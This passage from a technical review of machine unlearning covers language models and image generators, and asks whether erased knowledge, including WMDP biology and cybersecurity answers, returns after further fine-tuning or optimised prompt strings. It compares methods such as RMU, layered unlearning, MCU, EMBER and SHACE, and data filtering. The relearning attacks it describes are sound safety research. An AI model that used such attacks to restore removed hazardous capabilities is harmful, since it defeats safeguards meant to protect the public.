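| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.09 | Not reached (0 of 3) |

All four unlearning methods in the table removed the class almost perfectly from the model's answers, but the similarity of their representations to those of retrained models fell well outside the 0.78 to 0.84 range found among retrained models. SSD and POUR-D also recovered the class sooner than any retrained model, and at that point still recognised 77% to 83% of images from the other classes. SCRUB's fast recovery is weaker evidence that the class remained in the model, because by then the model could no longer recognise any other class.

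A low CKA does not show that knowledge remains. Amnesiac was furthest from the retrained models and never recovered, while POUR-D was the closest and recovered quickly. Yong and colleagues prove that two models can give identical outputs but have different representations. For example, one layer in a model can stretch the representation in one direction, and the next layer can undo the stretch.

### How much accuracy returns with further training

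For language models, the study that set the pattern for later work is Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They define removal in terms of the weights instead of the activations. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would then not be predictably different. This definition doesn't assume a frozen encoder, but nobody can compute it for a large model.

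Deeb and Roger therefore estimated it by training. They chose facts that are hard to guess from one another, erased them all from the model, and divided them into five groups of 157 questions. They then trained the model on four groups for up to six epochs and tested it on the fifth. If the facts are independent, training on four groups cannot teach the model the answers to the fifth, so any answers it recovers must have been in its weights.

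The tests covered RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Three sets of facts came from the model's original training: the years of historical events, subjects from the MMLU exam, and a version of WMDP with less overlap between questions. On all three, the erased models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same training. The unlearning settings limited the loss of accuracy on other material to 5%. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%, much of the erased knowledge about years came back.

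The 88% figure includes correct answers that come from guessing. If the original model scores 64% on four-choice questions, perfect erasure would leave it at the 25% expected from guessing, which is 39% of its original accuracy. A model that regains 88% of the original accuracy scores about 56%, so it has recovered about 80% of the accuracy above guessing.

Deeb and Roger also tested a model protected by Representation Noising, and its accuracy after further training matched that of the original model.

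Later studies mostly agree. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that relearning experiments have consistently recovered much of the erased knowledge with little data. *BLUR* (2025) tested three unlearning methods on several datasets. In every case, further training made the models' answers more like those of the original model, even when the training text had little to do with the erased subject. The effect was stronger when the text was closely related. The score counts wording shared with the original answers, so part of the increase could come from the models writing ordinary sentences again rather than recovering correct facts.

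### Erasing in layers

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suggest that ordinary unlearning adds one mechanism that suppresses all the erased material. Training on part of the material switches the mechanism off and so restores the rest. Their method tries to create several mechanisms. With three groups of facts, A, B and C, it works as follows:

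1. Erase A while training the model to keep B and C.
2. Erase A and B while keeping C.
3. Erase all three.

Training on C should then switch off only the last mechanism, leaving A and B suppressed by the earlier ones. Qian and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B with the WMDP questions, using RMU at each stage. The table shows accuracy on one group after further training on another. In the last two columns, that training used ordinary text instead of multiple-choice questions.

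| Trained on | Tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, text | Layered RMU, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| B | A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| C | B | 39% | 34% | 44% | 42% |
| A | B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| B | C | 46% | 50% | 48% | 54% |

Layering protected A well against training on C, but made C easier to recover by training on A or B. The developer chooses which facts to erase first, but does not control which ones an attacker already has. Averaged over the six rows, layering lowered accuracy from 42.5% to 38.5% when the training used questions, and only from 47.3% to 46.5% when it used text.

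The pattern in the table still supports separate mechanisms, since one shared mechanism would not make protection depend on the order of erasure. Layering two groups with SimNPO or RMU requires the model to tell them apart, and the number of pairs to distinguish grows quickly as groups are added. Qian and colleagues therefore expect the method to be hard to extend to many groups.

### Why relearning is cheap

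*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* attributes the speed of recovery to the geometry of the activations. It divides the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the text to be erased into principal components, perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mainly moves activations along the few components that account for most of the variation, and further training often reverses more than 90% of that movement.

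By treating training as approximately linear, the paper derives a formula for the share of the change that T steps of further training undo along component k:

share undone ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T),

where σₖ² is the variance along that component and c is a constant. Suppose c · σₖ² is 0.5 for a dominant component and 0.005 for a minor one. Ten steps then undo 99% of the change along the dominant component and 5% along the minor one. After 1,000 steps the minor component has also lost 99% of its change, so this formula describes a delay, not permanent removal. A further argument in the paper is that the gradients along minor components average out over different examples, so that even long training would not restore them reliably.

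The proposed remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), leaves the dominant components out of the erasure loss. The experiments combine MCU with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradients. They apply the combination to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of some of the model's layers away from their original directions. The table gives accuracy before and after further training, measured with Deeb and Roger's test.

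| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% → 50.5% | 27.9% → 47.6% | 30.7% → 37.4% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% → 43.3% | 32.2% → 39.5% | 31.7% → 33.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
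| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

The best combination kept biology accuracy at 26.4% after further training, close to the accuracy of guessing, and lowered the MMLU score by less than one point. This is a large improvement on the 2024 results. Much of the improvement comes from CIR, since adding MCU alone to RMU reduced the final cybersecurity score only from 54.6% to 53.9%.

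Accuracy before further training was a poor basis for ranking the methods. On cybersecurity, plain RMU and the best combination differed by less than three points before that training and by 23 points after it.

### Editing the embeddings

A language model begins by looking up a vector for each token, its *embedding*. Most erasure methods change later layers and leave the embeddings unchanged. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, argue that the embeddings hold some of the knowledge about a concept and help the model relearn the rest. Their method, EMBER, splits the embeddings into features that small groups of tokens share, selects the features related to the concept, and subtracts them. On Llama it changes the embeddings of at most 174 tokens per concept, about 0.14% of the vocabulary.

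In one test, researchers erased 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, then trained the models on a small set of paragraphs about each concept. Before erasure, Llama answered 84% of multiple-choice questions about the concepts correctly and Gemma answered 73%. The table gives accuracy after erasure and further training; guessing would score 25%. The CRISP method suppresses concept-related features in later layers.

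| Method | Llama, alone | Llama, with EMBER | Gemma, alone | Gemma, with EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 70% | 47% | 56% | 47% |
| CRISP | 76% | 52% | 55% | 42% |

EMBER barely changed Llama's accuracy after RMU, which was 22.8% without EMBER and 22.2% with it. It made a difference only after further training. Suslik and colleagues got the best result by combining EMBER with their own edit of the later layers, which left Llama at 29% after erasure and 35% after further training. This combination did more damage to Llama's other knowledge, lowering accuracy on similar subjects from 92% to 76% and on MMLU from 65.0% to 60.4%.

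The training paragraphs were about the erased concepts, so some of the regained accuracy may be new learning. EMBER might also slow new learning, because a model whose embedding for "Hogwarts" has lost most of its meaning may learn less from a paragraph about Hogwarts, whether or not its later layers still hold the old facts. Training a model that never knew the concept, with and without the same embedding edit, could separate these effects.

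### Image generators

Image generators can regain an erased concept from unrelated training. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased the concept "gun" from Stable Diffusion with seven methods. They then fine-tuned the resulting models to draw a particular dog from four photographs.

The success rate of attempts to generate a gun rose from 0.02 to 0.24 with the erasure method ESD and from 0 to 0.14 with another method, Co-Erasing. The rate changed less with the other methods, though some of them had erased the concept poorly to begin with. Of two further measures of recovery for ESD, one rose from 0.20 to 0.51 and the other fell from 0.47 to 0.24.

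Photographs of a dog contain no information about guns, so new learning cannot easily explain the increases. The concept must have remained in the weights in some form.

Li, Xiong and colleagues propose SHACE, a method that leaves 30 of the model's attention heads unchanged during erasure. Attention heads are the parts that combine information from different positions in the input. The protected heads are those whose outputs change least in ordinary fine-tuning, because erasure that relies on changing them may be undone when fine-tuning brings them back towards their original behaviour. After the training on dogs, the success rate for guns was 0.06 with SHACE and 0.34 for the same erasure without protected heads.

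The choice of heads seems to matter less than the explanation suggests, since protecting 30 random heads gave a rate of 0.04, slightly better than SHACE. But on the measure where ESD had reached 0.51, SHACE scored 0.16 and random heads scored 0.42. None of the methods, including SHACE, has a general guarantee that holds when someone trains directly on images of the erased concept.

### Old knowledge or new learning

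If further training raises a model's score on an erased capability from 30% to 60%, the training may have uncovered old knowledge, taught new knowledge, or both. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that common tests do not separate these explanations.

The clearest evidence from Feng and colleagues comes from Phi-1.5, a language model released before anyone had invented the TOFU authors, so its training data could not have included facts about them. The researchers trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors and tested it on questions about others. Accuracy rose significantly, although facts about one invented person should reveal nothing about another. The questions must share patterns that help a model choose the right option. A researcher who saw the same rise in an erased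 model might wrongly conclude that the erasure had failed.

Some tests search for a string of tokens that makes an erased model answer questions when placed before each one. In principle, the string could itself contain the answers. Feng and colleagues calculate that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, while the correct answers to 55% of 1,300 four-choice questions take about 1,430 bits.

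A string with enough capacity to encode the test answers does not necessarily encode them. If the search for the string uses only a handful of the questions, the other answers have to come from the erased model or another source, such as a second model that guides the search. Feng and colleagues tested a case with such a source by training a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised the answers. They then used it to find a string that raised the original Llama model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some of that rise could still come from better use of what the original model knew, because the experiment did not include a comparison with a string found without the memorised answers.

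How much of a capability appears to remain also depends on the form of the question. In one test on WMDP biology, an erased model with an added string chose the correct letter 53.9% of the time, but gave the right answer in its own words only 26.3% of the time. Further training similarly restored accuracy at choosing letters, but restored much less when researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, especially after NPO. The ranking of the erasure methods also changed with the form of the question.

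Feng and colleagues conclude that current tests can both overstate and understate how well erasure works. They recommend limiting and reporting how much information a test may add, and testing several forms of answer.

The best control is to give the same training to a model that never knew the facts. Suppose this raises its score from 30% to 45%, while the erased model rises from 30% to 60%. New learning can then account for 15 points of the erased model's 30-point gain. The other 15 are evidence of knowledge that survived the erasure, if the two models learn new material equally well.

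Deeb and Roger ran this control with randomly generated names and birth years. A model that had never seen the names reached at most 31.2% accuracy after training on some of them, so learning some birth years helped little with the others. They then taught the facts to a model and erased them. After erasure with RMU, further training restored most of the accuracy, which can't be new learning. After erasure with gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the model regained less than 35% of the original accuracy. The test can therefore distinguish between erasure methods.

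The control is easiest to run with invented facts, but these may be the least like hazardous knowledge. A model learns invented facts in a short extra round of training, and Deeb and Roger suspect that such changes are shallow and easy to reverse. The two methods that seemed to remove the birth years failed on facts from the model's original training. A method that removes TOFU's invented facts may likewise fail to remove knowledge of biology.

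For facts from original training, Deeb and Roger relied on choosing independent questions and did not compare against a model that had never learned the facts. Feng and colleagues show that the independence of the questions needs checking for each dataset. But their result does not show that the recovery of WMDP answers was illusory, because a rise on TOFU does not show how much information the WMDP questions contain about one another.

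### Models that never learned the material

A model trained without the hazardous material is a better baseline for judging erasure than the original model or random guessing. It shows how many questions a model can answer from general knowledge and test-taking skill, and how quickly a model learns the material when given it. An erased model that matches this baseline on both measures has lost whatever the material had added. By this standard, even the best method Goel and colleagues tested left about 40 times as much residual knowledge in Llama as retraining without the material did.

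In 2024, Deeb and Roger called it impractical to filter a large model's training data and retrain the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) nevertheless filtered training data, and reports that this builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. A cheaper option might be *distillation*, in which a new network learns to imitate the erased model's outputs. The new network does not acquire knowledge hidden in the old weights unless the outputs reveal it.

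Filtering can also support a guarantee that still holds after further training, which the bounds on Z cannot. Suppose the training data are independent of Y, the answer to some question. The weights depend only on those data and on random choices made during training, so they are also independent of Y. If the model is then trained on other material independent of Y, it can still only guess the answer.

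Real filters miss some documents. Suppose the missed documents reveal the answers to 5% of a set of four-choice questions, and nothing in the data helps with the others. Even an attacker who extracts everything from the weights can then answer at most 0.05 + 0.95 · 25%, or 28.75%, correctly on average. This equals the earlier limit for a frozen representation with ε = 0.05, but here it holds however the attacker changes the weights.

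The assumption that the remaining data carry no information about the answer is reasonable for an arbitrary fact, such as a date or a catalogue number, but not for an answer that a capable model can work out from ordinary chemistry or biology. Deeb and Roger's test has the same limitation. They say it cannot assess the removal of a skill such as programming, because practice on some problems legitimately helps with others.

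The guarantee also no longer holds if an attacker who already has the relevant documents trains the model on them or puts them in the prompt. A filtered model may then use the documents as effectively as any other model of similar ability.
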